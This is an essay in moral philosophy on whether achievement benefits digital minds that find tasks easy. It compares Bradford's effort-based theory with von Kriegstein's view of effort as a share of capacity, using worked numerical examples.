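# Achievement as a welfare good for minds to whom tasks come easily

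## What achievement is and why it may be good for the achiever

In moral philosophy, an achievement is a process that ends in a product the agent competently brought about. Examples include running a marathon, writing a novel and finding the cure for a disease. Many philosophers count achievement among the things that make a life go well for the person living it, apart from any pleasure or usefulness it brings. Most of them also think an achievement has to be difficult, and several think it is worth more the harder it was for the achiever.

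That last idea is hard to apply to very capable agents. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem after a year's struggle, and a digital mind, one that runs on computer hardware, proves the same theorem in a second. The theorem is equally useful whoever proves it, but whether both provers gain the same good depends on what that good consists in. If it lies in overcoming difficulty, the mathematician seems to have gained far more, and a mind to which almost every task comes easily may go without this good however much it gets done. If it lies in skill, in the complexity of the plan or in the result, the digital mind may have gained as much as she did, and could gain as much again a second later. All this supposes that a digital mind has a welfare, so that its life can go better or worse for it. Philosophers dispute that, but we will assume it from here on for the sake of argument.

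### Achievement in theories of welfare

"Welfare" and "well-being" both mean what is good for someone in its own right, rather than as a means to something else. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, so a proof benefits the one who finds it only through the enjoyment it brings. Desire theorists hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants, whether or not one ever learns of it, so the mathematician and the digital mind benefit equally from a proof if they wanted it equally. Objective-list theorists hold that several things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Achievement appears as a good in its own right mainly on these lists.

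Lists of welfare goods differ, but several include achievement. James Griffin, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (1998), suggests happiness, accomplishment, deep personal relations and knowledge of certain basic metaphysical and moral matters. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, names loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He omits knowledge and suggests that when it seems good for someone, the real benefit may be achieving an aim of inquiry or exercising an intellectual virtue.

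One argument for counting achievement as a welfare good starts from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any experience she liked, including that of writing a great novel, while she lay plugged in. Many people say they would refuse to use it. According to Griffin, they would explain that they want to accomplish something with their lives, and the machine supplies only the impression of having done so. A hedonist can answer that people enjoy their projects more when they believe the projects matter for their own sake, which would explain the refusal without showing that it is wise.

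Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, offers a more controlled test. He compares two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more significant achievement, and judges that life better for the person living it. He argues that extra pleasure, friendship or knowledge need not explain the difference, because people give up pleasure and friends for the sake of a goal, and some never learn that they succeeded, so they cannot have enjoyed knowing it. The test gives some support to achievement as a separate good. It helps less with the theorem, because anyone who runs the test pictures human lives, where significant achievements have nearly always been hard. It leaves open whether the judgement would hold for a life in which they came easily.

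Thomas Hurka approaches achievement through perfectionism, the view that developing and exercising certain central capacities, such as reason or the will, is good in itself. A perfectionist can explain why knowledge, friendship and achievement belong on a list of goods by saying that each involves the excellent exercise of such a capacity. Most perfectionists speak of *human* capacities, however, so anyone applying the view to a digital mind has to decide which of its capacities are central and why.

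Some philosophers have begun to apply these theories to machines. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask whether AI agents could have the usual items on these lists. They think that language agents can have knowledge. For achievement they turn to perfectionism, and conclude that on perfectionist theories Voyager, a 2023 AI system, or others with a similar architecture could over time have significant amounts of well-being. Applying the theories to machines as well as people assumes that one account of well-being covers every being whose life can go well or badly. That is the usual view, though some philosophers hold that humans and other creatures need different accounts. Fletcher's version also requires an achiever to have aims, because to achieve something is to succeed in an aim. A program that printed a proof without aiming at anything would therefore have achieved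 nothing.

### Process, product and competence

Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) gives the most developed account of what an achievement is. For Bradford, every achievement is a process that culminates in a product. The product may be separate from the activity, as a novel is from the writing of it, or it may be the activity itself, as when someone plays a piece of music. This structure is not enough for an achievement, since an acorn's growth into an oak is also a process with a product.

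The acorn lacks competence. Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, illustrates this part of Bradford's account with a person who unwittingly stumbles on the cure for cancer. The discovery is enormously valuable, but it is not her achievement, because she did not cause it in the right way. Pritchard (2010), in *Achievements, luck and value*, similarly contrasts a gold medallist who beats a strong field with one who wins because injury has kept every rival from competing. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, imagines someone who founds a company to get rich. The company goes bankrupt, but the founder then inherits millions from a rich uncle, so he gets the riches he was striving for only as a windfall.

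Luck does not always cancel an achievement. To exclude windfalls, Bradford requires enough competence in the process to make the result creditable to the agent. She rejects the requirement that the process be reliable, meaning that it would also have produced the result had circumstances been slightly different, because the winner of a close race among very skilled runners could easily have lost and still deserves the credit. Bradford gives the development of penicillin as an example of a genuine achievement that involved a good deal of luck, while Portmore classes Alexander Fleming's discovery of the mould's antibacterial properties as a windfall, the result of careless handling of bacterial cultures. Both can be right if the accidental discovery and the skilled work of making a medicine from it were separate events.

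A digital mind that reasons its way to a proof easily meets these conditions. It goes through a process, however short, that results in a product, and it may be more competent than any mathematician. Only a machine that produced a valid proof by stringing symbols together at random would be like the lucky cancer researcher.

The dispute is about whether the process must also be difficult. Tying one's shoelaces is no achievement for a healthy adult, but it may well be one for someone with advanced Parkinson's disease. Both tie their laces competently, so the obvious difference is how hard the task is for each of them, which philosophers call agent-relative difficulty. Bradford makes such difficulty a condition of achievement and explains it by the intense effort the agent puts in. She points out that learning to drive is an achievement, whereas routine driving afterwards is not. On this view,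 proving the theorem may be no more an achievement for the digital mind than tying shoelaces is for a healthy adult.

That conclusion depends on how one explains the shoelace case. Hirji agrees that achievement is relative to the agent but denies that it has to be difficult; she asks whether the activity tests the limit of one of the agent's capacities. Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, keeps the difficulty requirement but measures difficulty by the effort that others engaged in similar activities would need. On this account, a proof that took its author no effort could still count as difficult if it would have taken those others a great deal.

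### Why the product's value is not enough

According to what Bradford calls the Simple Product View, an achievement is worth exactly as much as its product. This view fits the case of a cancer cure well, and it explains why people care more about some achievements than others. It also implies that the mathematician's proof and the digital mind's proof of the same theorem are equally valuable achievements, and that the mathematician's year of struggle adds no value.

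Mount Everest is the standard counterexample to the view that only the product of an achievement matters. Most people regard climbing it as a great achievement but don't regard taking a helicopter to the top as one, even though being at the top has little value in itself. If only the product mattered, the climber would have done no better than the helicopter passenger, and the climb would have been wasted effort.

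A defender of the Simple Product View can answer that the climb is itself the product, because the mountaineer's aim was to *climb* Everest, and climbing it is a valuable display of courage, strength and tenacity. Bradford replies that each of these descriptions relies on difficulty to explain why the climb is valuable. This reply is strong against tenacity but weaker against skill, which can be admirable when it looks effortless. Still, the helicopter case shows that two people can reach the same result and only one of them achieve something. Hobbies also suggest this, since, as Bradford observes, people bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better.

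An achievement's product can also affect its value. Bradford allows that a valuable product makes an achievement more valuable, but she does not count this as part of its essential value, the value it has simply as an achievement. Hirji goes further and argues that the essential value of some achievements, especially creative ones, depends partly on the quality of what the agent makes.

Portmore isolates achievement value by setting aside two other benefits. One is the benefit a person would have had from the product if it had come to her as a windfall, and the other is the benefit she would have had from the process if it had failed. Achievement value is whatever good the success does her beyond these two. Dunkle's example is an artist who makes a beautiful and original work and immediately loses it in a studio fire. He holds that her life has gone better for having made it, although nobody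 will ever look at it.

Portmore's sum is a bigger problem for perfectionists than it may seem. A climber who turns back just below the summit has exercised her will and reason almost as fully as one who reaches it, so most of what perfectionists value lies in the process and would be present even if she failed. Bradford can reply that when will and reason are exercised together in one process that reaches its product, they form a whole worth more than its parts. The corresponding question for the digital mind is how much it exercises any capacity in a second of work.

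### How great an achievement is, and how much good it does

Whether something counts as an achievement, how great an achievement it is, and how much good it does the achiever are separate questions. Dunkle's trip to fetch the mail is not an achievement. A perfect soufflé and the first ascent of Everest both are, and the ascent is clearly the greater one. But how great an achievement is does not determine how much it benefits the achiever. In an example made famous by John Rawls, a brilliant mathematician devotes herself to counting the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Suppose she finishes the count after long and careful work. Simon Keller holds that achieving a goal benefits a person even when the goal is irrational. T. M. Scanlon restricts the benefit to rational goals, so someone who follows him could accept that the count was a feat of endurance but deny that it did her any good.

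Portmore lists several principles that philosophers have used to decide how much an achievement adds to a person's welfare. These principles can be combined, and they have different implications for the theorem.

| What makes the benefit larger | What follows for the two provers |
|---|---|
| How much the agent wanted the goal | They gain alike if they wanted the proof equally |
| How much productive effort went into it | The mathematician gains more, unless a second of computing can be a great effort |
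| How much the agent sacrificed for it | The mathematician gains more if the year cost her things she cared about and the second cost the digital mind nothing |
| How difficult it was | By an absolute standard they gain alike; by a standard relative to each agent, the mathematician gains more |
| How complex or comprehensive the goal was | They gain alike if their goals had the same structure of subordinate goals |
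| How valuable the goal's object is | They gain alike |

Keller defends the principle about effort. Portmore rejects it and defends the one about sacrifice.

All six principles concern what is good *for* someone, but much of the literature on achievement concerns what is good in a wider sense, whether or not it is good for anyone. The serenity of a Vermeer, for example, is good without being good for the painting. Bradford and Hirji write mainly about value in this wider sense, and Hirji explicitly leaves open how the value of exercising one's capacities fits into a theory of well-being. Portmore notes that Hurka's discussions of achievement are also about the good in this sense. Keller, Portmore and Dunkle write about welfare. An argument that a digital mind's proof is valuable therefore needs a further premise to show that the digital mind is better off.

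Whether the value of achievement depends on struggle matters when resources are scarce. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and they suggest that digital "super-achievers" could be one variety. If digital minds can gain achievement value quickly and with few resources, the same energy and hardware may do far more good for them than for people, which would give them a strong moral claim to it. Achievement supports that claim much less if its value depends on a struggle that such minds seldom have.

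## Difficulty as intense effort

Whether easy work can ever be an achievement depends on what makes work difficult. Bradford argues that a task is difficult when it requires a great deal of intense effort, and that an achievement is good largely because it required that effort. She first defended this view in *The Value of Achievements* (2013) and worked out the details in her book two years later. Those details determine whether a very capable mind could make up for the ease of each task by doing an enormous number of them, and whether it might gain more from hard tasks than any human can.

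### From features to effort

On Bradford's view, a task is difficult only for some agent, or for some class of agents such as adult humans. She argues that for any task that seems difficult, we can imagine an alien who would find it easy. We think of Everest as hard for anyone to climb only because we tacitly have human climbers in mind.

Bradford then claims that an achievement must be difficult for the achiever. Von Kriegstein (2019) points out in *On Being Difficult* that this is a separate step. Someone could agree that all difficulty is relative to an agent and still hold that an achievement is whatever is difficult for most adults.

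A task can demand effort for many reasons, such as being physically heavy, calling for several skills at once, or drawing on a lot of knowledge. Bradford finds nothing that all these features share except that they make people exert themselves, so she concludes that exertion is what makes a task difficult. Complexity makes a task difficult only when it makes the task effortful. Talking in one's native language is complex but not at all difficult. A task can also be difficult without being complex, such as holding a heavy rock overhead for a couple of minutes. She treats improbability the same way. Winning the lottery is unlikely, but she thinks people who call it difficult are speaking loosely.

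Von Kriegstein doubts that effort covers everything people mean by difficulty. Carrying boxes and furniture downstairs takes intense effort, but in one ordinary sense it isn't difficult, because anyone strong enough who keeps at it will succeed. Hitting two home runs in a softball game is difficult in that sense, even though a player who manages it may have tried no harder than she does every weekend. He concludes that Bradford has described one kind of difficulty, which he calls hardness, and that there is at least one other. He grants that a harder struggle makes for a greater achievement, but denies that this is the only thing that does.

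### Counting effort

Bradford treats effort as primitive, so she doesn't define it in more basic terms, and she hopes that no later analysis will undermine the claims she bases on it. Dunkle takes her to mean the strain a person feels when exerting herself. But von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, notes that she sometimes writes as if effort had to overcome an inner resistance. That would create a puzzle about people so absorbed in their work that they exert themselves enormously without having to force themselves.

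Effort can be quantified even without a definition. Bradford counts it in "eff-minutes", which combine its intensity and duration. Eight units of effort kept up for ten minutes come to eighty eff-minutes.

Simply adding up amounts of effort gives absurd results. Watching undemanding television takes a little effort, so enough hours of it would add up to more effort than an hour of desperate exertion. Bradford compares this to the "repugnant conclusion" in population ethics, the claim that a vast population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. To avoid the problem, she counts only effort above a threshold of intensity.

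Suppose the threshold for intense effort is five units, and a mathematician working on a proof spends five hours on routine checking at three units and five hours on hard thinking at eight. A more experienced colleague does the same routine checking but needs only two hours of hard thinking, at six units. For both, only the hard thinking is above the threshold.

| Activity | Effort spent | All eff-minutes | Intense eff-minutes |
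|---|---|---|---|
| The mathematician's proof | 300 minutes at 3, 300 minutes at 8 | 3,300 | 2,400 |
| Her colleague's proof | 300 minutes at 3, 120 minutes at 6 | 1,620 | 720 |
| Sixty hours of television | 3,600 minutes at 1 | 3,600 | 0 |
| A digital mind's effortless proof | 1 second at 1 | about 0.02 | 0 |

The television viewer spends the most effort overall, but none of it counts. The table includes all the effort from any minute in which effort is above the threshold. Including only the part above five units would give the mathematician 900 and her colleague 120, and the two zeros wouldn't change. Either way, the threshold doesn't entirely remove Bradford's worry, since effort just above it can still outweigh a short burst of extreme exertion if it lasts long enough.

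A task is difficult only if the total intense effort it requires exceeds a level set by the kind of activity. Bradford puts that level some way above the average for activities of that kind. Marathons take more effort than board games, so a difficult board game can take far less effort than an easy marathon. If proofs like the mathematician's take 1,500 intense eff-minutes on average, and a difficult one must take at least 500 more, then hers is difficult and her colleague's is not.

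Bradford's "kinds" can be very broad. *Agents and Achievement*, an unsigned essay on her book, reports her comparison of backgammon, which is about average in difficulty for a board game, with the Hawaii marathon, which is fairly easy for a marathon. As things to do on a Sunday afternoon, though, the marathon is much more difficult. Von Kriegstein objects that every activity belongs to countless kinds, so whether something is an achievement will depend on how the person judging it chooses to classify it. That is awkward for a theory of what achievements really are. The mathematician's proof could stop being an achievement if we classed it with the great proofs of the century. Classification makes no difference to the digital mind's proof, because a score of zero is too low for any kind.

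Bradford calls her view absolute, though she also claims that difficulty is relative to the agent. Dunkle reads her as holding that the level of effort that makes a task difficult is the same for everyone, while the effort a task takes varies from one agent to another. On this reading, Bradford rejects a standard that rises or falls with each agent's maximum capacity. This fits better than the reading in *Agents and Achievement*, on which a given race has a fixed difficulty whoever runs it, because that would conflict with her own example of the shoelaces.

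### Why effort might be good

Most people avoid difficulty when they can, so we need an explanation of how it could make anything better. Bradford's main example is A Tale of Two Novels, which Hassan (2015) quotes at length in *Gwen Bradford, Achievement*. Smith writes a novel with the usual mixture of good days, writer's block and discarded chapters. Jones goes through all of that, but his house also burns down with several months of his work in it, his dog dies, his wife leaves him, and he suffers from severe depression throughout. Bradford judges that Jones's achievement is better. Since the two novels are equally good, she infers that the extra difficulty made it better.

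Bradford (2016) gives a perfectionist explanation in *Featured Philosop-her*, describing the will as a characteristic human capacity that earlier perfectionists had overlooked. She identifies such capacities by looking for ones that nearly everyone exercises, more or less unavoidably, and that seem worth exercising. Reason meets these criteria, and she thinks the will does too. To exercise the will is to exert effort, so a difficult task exercises it a great deal. Bringing something about competently exercises reason, because the agent has to understand what she is doing.

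An achievement exercises the will and reason together. Someone who struggles through a proof exercises both in one process with one outcome, while someone who holds up a rock all morning and solves easy puzzles all afternoon exercises them separately. Bradford calls the combined process an organic unity because it is worth more than the sum of its parts. If W is the value of exercising the will, R the value of exercising reason, and U the extra value of their union, then an achievement is worth W + R + U, not counting the usefulness of its product.

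This sum does not include talent, so the account is egalitarian. Hirji imagines two songwriters who work equally hard. One is gifted and writes beautiful songs, while the other writes dull ones, yet on Bradford's account their achievements have the same essential value. Likewise, a third-grader's solution to a simple equation might be as great an achievement as a mathematician's new proof, if the child tried as hard.

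The account also counts some failures as achievements. In her 2025 paper *Failure*, Bradford repeats her earlier claim that a difficult and competent process can be an achievement even when the agent misses her goal. She now adds that reaching a goal has its own value, because the purpose of practical reason is to attain ends.

Hassan objects that the story of the two novelists doesn't distinguish between two sorts of obstacle. Both men face the difficulties of writing a good novel, but Jones's fire and bereavement come from outside the task. Poor racquets and a crumbling court also make tennis harder, but they seem to spoil the game more than they add to the players' achievement. Weightlifters who want a harder challenge add weight to the bar rather than numb their fingers, and it isn't obvious that a lift with numb fingers would be worth as much as an equally hard lift with a heavier bar.

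Hirji makes a similar point using Virginia Woolf's story of Shakespeare's imaginary sister. Judith is as gifted as her brother William, but her family keeps her at housework and marries her off against her will, and she manages only a few middling sonnets. If she exerts more effort than William does, Bradford's account gives her sonnets greater essential value than his plays, and greater than the far better poems she would have written with less to overcome. One can admire Judith's determination and still think that injustice deprived her of achievements. Bradford could explain William's advantage by the value of his works, which her account allows to count separately. But Bradford would still have no good explanation of Judith's own loss, which seems to be that she never got the chance to do what she was capable of.

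Judging that Jones achieved more is also different from judging that the extra achievement was good for him. The example plainly supports admiration for Jones, but a conclusion about his welfare needs the further premise that a more valuable achievement does more good to the person who achieves it. Bradford can accept that Jones had a much worse year overall, since losing a home and a marriage could easily outweigh anything he gained from finishing the book under such conditions.

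### Whether difficulty is simply bad for us

An older objection holds that difficulty harms whoever faces it. Dunkle finds its clearest statement in Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German pessimist. Schopenhauer thought that people hardly notice what goes according to their will but immediately feel every obstacle as painful. A difficult project would then be a long series of pains, with the relief at the end as its only reward. Friedrich Nietzsche, by contrast, ridiculed theories that measure the value of things by pleasure and pain, and claimed to want more suffering where others wanted to abolish it.

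Dunkle sides with Nietzsche, but for less dramatic reasons. The strain of writing is not much like a headache, and an artist may agree that a work took great effort while denying that it was a pain to make. We would not expect her to regret an ambitious success because it was hard. Dunkle also imagines offering her an easier project that would be just as beautiful and bring the same pay and recognition. It is far from clear that she would take it, or that she would be better off if she did.

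These observations are evidence against Schopenhauer's claim that every obstacle hurts, but weaker evidence that difficulty is good in itself, because the artist might prefer the harder project for the interest and satisfaction she expects from it. Bradford tries to rule this out by imagining a utopia where people can have anything they need at the touch of a button and can cure boredom with a pill. She thinks they would still look for challenges. Since they would need neither the results nor relief from boredom, she concludes that they would be choosing the difficulty for its own sake. But the pill doesn't supply the particular pleasure of mastering something, so a hedonist can still explain their choice by that pleasure. And people who evolved and grew up among obstacles may want challenges for reasons that a different kind of mind would not share.

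Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017), a blog post broadly sympathetic to Bradford, raises a doubt that comes closer to the theorem. At university, the blogger solved mathematics problems by plodding, brute-force methods, while a friend found short, elegant solutions. The blogger's methods were more difficult, yet the blogger regarded the friend's solutions as the greater achievements. Finding the elegant solutions may have been harder than it seemed. If it wasn't, people sometimes admire a solution, at least in mathematics, partly because it took so little work.

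### A mind that does not need to try

Suppose a digital mind proves an important theorem without intense effort. On Bradford's account, the proof was not difficult for it and so was not an achievement. W is zero, and without an exercise of the will there is no union of will and reason to provide U. The theorem's importance makes no difference, because a valuable product cannot make an easy process an achievement. Bradford accepts the same verdict about a violin virtuoso who effortlessly plays a famously hard piece.

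Completing more easy tasks does not help either, because effort below the intensity threshold adds no achievement value. A mind that proved a billion easy theorems would gain none, whereas if all effort counted, its tiny exertions could add up to a large total.

A digital mind that finds a proof easily might still gain something other than achievement. If it understands the proof, it exercises reason, so R remains. In *Failure*, Bradford gives peeling a banana and answering the telephone as examples of success without achievement, because someone attains an end by her own efforts, but the efforts are not intense enough to make the activity difficult. The easy proof would be a success in this sense, though a far more sophisticated one. On her later theory, it has value because practical reason has attained its end, and further value if the mind gains knowledge. On this account, the digital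 mind lacks the good of achievement but can still have other perfectionist goods, which might be large.

The argument that a digital mind gains no achievement value from a proof it finds easy assumes that a task must be difficult for the achiever herself. Bradford's best-known cases don't settle whether this is true. The shoelaces case shows that difficulty for the agent can be enough, but the healthy adult who ties them easily is doing something almost everyone else finds easy too. The digital mind's proof is easy for the prover and extremely hard for other people, a combination the shoelaces case doesn't test. A virtuoso's performance does combine the two, and von Kriegstein observes that intuition about that case goes against Bradford.

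We should also be careful about inferring ease from speed. If we count clock time, a mind that matched the mathematician's 2,400 intense eff-minutes in one second would have to exert 144,000 units of effort, 18,000 times the intensity of her hardest thinking. But if we count experienced time, and the mind experienced that second as ten hours of thought, it could have worked exactly as hard as she did. For people, the two ways of counting almost always give the same result, but for a fast digital mind the choice between them could determine whether a proof was a great achievement or a trivial one.

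### A mind that can try harder

Bradford's account is only partly egalitarian. In a remark that von Kriegstein quotes from her book, she says that "some people can try harder than others". She also compares two runners who keep the same pace, one of whom has more effort in reserve. She argues that the reserve does not affect how difficult the present run is, but means that this runner could do even more difficult things. In *Failure* she describes her original theory as holding that exercising the will and reason is good and that more of it is better.

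Together these claims suggest that a mind capable of more effort than any human could have greater achievements than any human. It could do this by trying for longer, without trying more intensely. The mathematician's five hours of hard thinking in a day gave her 2,400 intense eff-minutes. A mind that could keep up the same eight units day and night would reach 11,520, nearly five times as many. If it could also sustain eighty units instead of eight, the daily total would be 115,200.

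This is consistent with the verdict on the effortless proof, because the same mind could gain nothing from a theorem it found easy and an enormous amount from a problem that stretched it. Unused capacity adds no value, so the argument for superhuman achievement depends on the premise that the mind meets tasks that require its full effort.

The argument also depends on effort in a digital mind being the same quantity as effort in a person, so that one scale can measure both. Bradford leaves effort undefined, which causes little trouble among humans, who can roughly compare their efforts by how they feel and how they affect the body. But without a definition, we can't tell whether a process in a computer amounts to eight units of effort, eighty or none. "More is better" also doesn't imply that twice the effort is twice as good. If the value of extra effort levels off, a mind that tried fifty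 times as hard might gain only slightly more than the mathematician.

Von Kriegstein asks why the ability to try hard should help an agent achieve more difficult things when no other ability does. Bradford's perfectionism gives part of an answer, because trying exercises the will, whereas talent often reduces the need to try. But she selected the will by looking at human life, where nearly everyone exercises it. The abstract of her 2026 chapter *Perfectionism*, listed on PhilPeople, likewise ties well-being to capacities central to human nature. A perfectionist who wants to count a digital mind's efforts as good for it therefore has to show either that the will is central to that mind's nature or that exercising a will is good for any being that has one.

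## Effort as an amount, as a share of capacity, and as sacrifice

How we measure effort determines whether a mind that can try harder than any human can also achieve more. Bradford measures effort as an amount, so a mind that can exert more of it can have greater achievements. We could instead measure effort as the share of its capacity that a mind uses, which can never exceed 100%. In *Effort and Achievement*, von Kriegstein (2017) distinguishes the two measures and argues that the share matters more. If he is right, a digital mind's enormous capacity gives it no advantage in effort and makes most of its tasks count for very little.

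### Effort as spending one's own resources

For von Kriegstein, to make an effort is to dedicate internal resources, physical or mental, to a task. He imagines two brothers, a lumberjack and a philosopher, who both come home tired and each think the other has the easy job. Both have made an effort, though they have used different kinds of resources. By "internal" he means resources that a person can direct at will, as she directs her limbs and thoughts. Blood is inside the body, but the amount a donor gives is a poor measure of her effort, because she controls her blood only as she controls her money, by deciding what happens to it.

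A case he calls Math Test seems to show that effort must be something other than the resources a person spends. Billy and Liz are equally gifted at mathematics, and both score 90 per cent on a test that takes fifteen minutes of concentration. Billy loves mathematics and gets straight to work. Liz keeps wanting to think about the novel she is reading, and only she is exhausted afterwards. Since their ability and results were the same, they seem to have spent the same resources, so perhaps Liz's extra effort consisted in forcing herself to concentrate.

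Von Kriegstein replies that Liz had a second task besides the mathematics, keeping her mind off the novel, and that this used mental resources too. He compares two people who carry identical televisions out of their living rooms, one of them with an eight-year-old son trying to drag the television back. That parent works harder, but no one would say that he exerts a special son-resisting kind of effort. This also explains how people can exert themselves enormously while absorbed in their work. Athletes at the limit of their powers sometimes say that performing feels effortless, which von Kriegstein attributes to a lack of temptation. By the same reasoning, a digital mind that never got distracted or reluctant could still be making a great effort.

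The case assumes that resisting temptation takes mental resources, and von Kriegstein refers his readers to a popular book on willpower for the evidence. But Bermúdez and Massin report in *Efforts and their Feelings* that psychologists now largely regard "ego depletion", the theory that self-control draws down a limited store, as a failed paradigm. Extra incentives also reduce the drop in people's performance after a supposedly depleting task, which is hard to explain if the store has simply run low. Von Kriegstein's conclusion can still hold, because a resource can be limited without running down. Liz can attend to only so much at once, and whatever attention she uses to keep the novel out of her mind is unavailable for the test.

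It is harder to say whether Liz's second task makes her test result a greater achievement. On von Kriegstein's account, all the effort she spent resisting the novel seems to count towards the test, because she resisted it in order to pass. Hassan's worry about Jones's burnt house then applies in a milder form, since Liz's obstacle has no more to do with mathematics than a fire has to do with writing a novel.

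### Amounts and shares

The distinction between amounts and shares comes from a case that von Kriegstein adapts from Bradford. Betty is running a ten-kilometre race when, for five minutes, the Fairy Godmother of Abilities makes her able to exert ten times as much effort as before. Betty doesn't notice and keeps running just as hard. Her friend Steph, who knows about the magic, yells at her to try harder. Betty thinks her effort never changed, while Steph thinks Betty hardly tried during those five minutes.

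In von Kriegstein's view, both are right because they mean different things by effort. Betty means absolute effort, the total amount of her own resources that she spends. Steph means percentage effort, that amount as a share of what Betty has available. If Betty was giving everything before the magic, her absolute effort stayed the same during those five minutes, but her percentage effort fell to 10 per cent.

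He illustrates the difference with two political donors. One gives 31 million dollars, 1 per cent of his fortune, and the other gives 2,500 dollars, half of everything he has. The first makes the greater financial effort in absolute terms, but the second makes the greater effort as a percentage of what he could give. Bradford's remark that some people can try harder than others is true of absolute effort but necessarily false of percentage effort, because everyone's maximum is 100 per cent.

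Researchers who study physical effort also disagree about which quantity to measure. Massin (2024), in *The nature and difficulty of physical efforts*, notes that some record the force with which a person grips a device, while others divide that force by the greatest force she can exert. He raises the possibility that the first figure measures how intense an effort is and the second how difficult it is. When an adult and a child lift the same pumpkin at the same speed, they exert the same force, but lifting it is harder for the child.

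Von Kriegstein gives percentage effort the larger role in achievement for much the same reason. Swimming a thousand metres is a greater achievement for a third-grader than for the Olympic champion Michael Phelps. The child may not spend more resources than Phelps, but she goes closer to her limit. People also tend to admire those who work near their limits, even when the goal is as trivial as a personal best in an amateur sport.

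This view seems to conflict with people's admiration for effortless success, such as the blogger's admiration for his friend's elegant solutions. Von Kriegstein argues that such success is a sign of great ability, and that people admire the ability. If two people reach the same result equally competently, he thinks it is more of an achievement for the less able one, who had to make up the difference by effort. His explanation is plausible for envy among students, but less convincing for the blogger, who was comparing the solutions themselves.

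The absolute amount of effort still matters indirectly. Von Kriegstein suggests that a success is more of an achievement the more the agent's actions raised its chances. That is why winning a lottery isn't much of an achievement, and why a pitcher who studies the opposing batters deserves credit for beating them. Of two equally skilled agents, the one who spends more resources is generally more likely to succeed, whatever share of her total they make up, because resources kept in reserve don't help.

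Von Kriegstein has to choose carefully the baseline against which he measures an agent's chances of success. Someone who crosses a street raises her chance of reaching the other side from almost nothing to near certainty, but this is no great feat. He therefore prefers to compare her chances with those of a standardised agent who pursued the same goal, though he leaves open how to define that agent.

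### The formula

To calculate effort as a share of capacity, we must decide which resources were available to the agent, and the longer the period we consider, the more she could have spent. Von Kriegstein rejects counting only the hours of actual work, because someone who worked for one hour at 50 per cent of her maximum intensity and one hour at 90 per cent would have the same share, 70 per cent, as someone who worked for two hours at each. Counting all the time from the start of the project to its completion gives duration some weight but penalises people for taking breaks. A man who did his second shift on Thursday rather than Wednesday would have a lower share, even though he hadn't worked less hard.

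Von Kriegstein's solution is to count the whole period in which the agent could have pursued the goal successfully:

**Percentage effort = absolute effort spent on the goal ÷ the most absolute effort the agent could have spent between adopting the goal and the last moment it could be reached**

The deadline for achieving a goal may be part of the goal, as when a student aims to finish college in four years. It may also depend on events. For example, someone who wants her role model's recognition must win it while the role model is alive. If there is no earlier limit, the deadline is the agent's own death.

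Suppose a person can exert 100 units of effort a day, a digital mind can exert 100,000, and both have 100 days to prove a theorem. The proof takes the person 5,000 units and the mind 50.

| Task, with 100 days available | Effort spent | Most that the agent could have spent | Percentage effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's proof | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| The mind's proof | 50 | 10,000,000 | 0.0005% |
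| The same proof, if it cost the mind as much as the person | 5,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.05% |
| A goal that takes half of what the mind has | 5,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 50% |

The person's share is 100,000 times the mind's, because the mind needs only a hundredth of the effort to find the proof and has a thousand times the capacity for effort. Even if the mind were no more efficient than the person, its share would be only 0.05 per cent.

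To match the person on von Kriegstein's main measure, the mind needs a goal that takes 5,000,000 units of effort. That is a thousand times the effort she spent on her proof, so on Bradford's measure the mind's achievement could be far greater than hers, provided the effort was intense enough.

A similar issue arises for humans who improve their abilities. Robert Nozick imagined a transformation machine that could turn its users into any sort of person they wanted to be, and worried that they would have no limits left to strain against. *Achievement and Enhancement* (Forsberg and Skelton 2019) replies that enhancement might turn some present achievements into lesser ones, but that other activities could be just as much achievements for enhanced people as today's are for us. Under the formula, an agent whose capacity grows a thousandfold would then need goals that take a thousand times the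 amount of effort.

Von Kriegstein holds that, other things being equal, an achievement is greater if it takes a larger share of the agent's capacity. He doesn't say how much greater, so these figures don't imply that the person's achievement is 100,000 times as valuable as the mind's. He also favours an account on which some of the other factors in an achievement's greatness are the same for every agent, which would explain why Phelps's swims are greater achievements than the third-grader's. The mind's tiny share therefore shows only that its effort adds almost nothing to the achievement.

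The mind also loses nothing by producing proofs routinely. Von Kriegstein rejects the idea that an achievement has to stand out in the achiever's life, because if it did, the best way to have a life full of great achievements would be to do very little most of the time. A mind that gave half its capacity to one demanding problem after another would make a large effort every time, measured as a share of capacity.

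### Effort that doesn't count

If effort makes an achievement greater, working inefficiently would seem to make it greater too. Von Kriegstein avoids this by excluding wasted effort. He first considers counting only the least effort with which that particular agent could have reached the goal, but this depends on what we assume the agent could have done. Suppose Ahmed solves problems by trial and error out of habit. If we treat his habits as fixed, he couldn't have succeeded with less effort, and by the same reasoning no one ever wastes effort. If we ignore his habits, we no longer measure how hard the task was for him.

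So von Kriegstein counts all effort in pursuit of the goal, except effort that the agent believes doesn't improve her chances of success. Ahmed's trial and error counts because he thinks he needs it. If he continues with a method after deciding that it can't work, the further effort doesn't count. When he pushes harder than he has to, the extra effort counts only if he thinks it is helping.

This prevents a digital mind from inflating its share by dawdling. Suppose it finds a proof using 50 units and knows the proof is correct, but uses another 4,999,950 units checking it. The extra work adds nothing unless it serves some further goal the mind has adopted. Oddly, the rule also implies that if two minds use 5,000,000 units on the same unnecessary checks, and only one realises that the checks are pointless, the other has the greater achievement.

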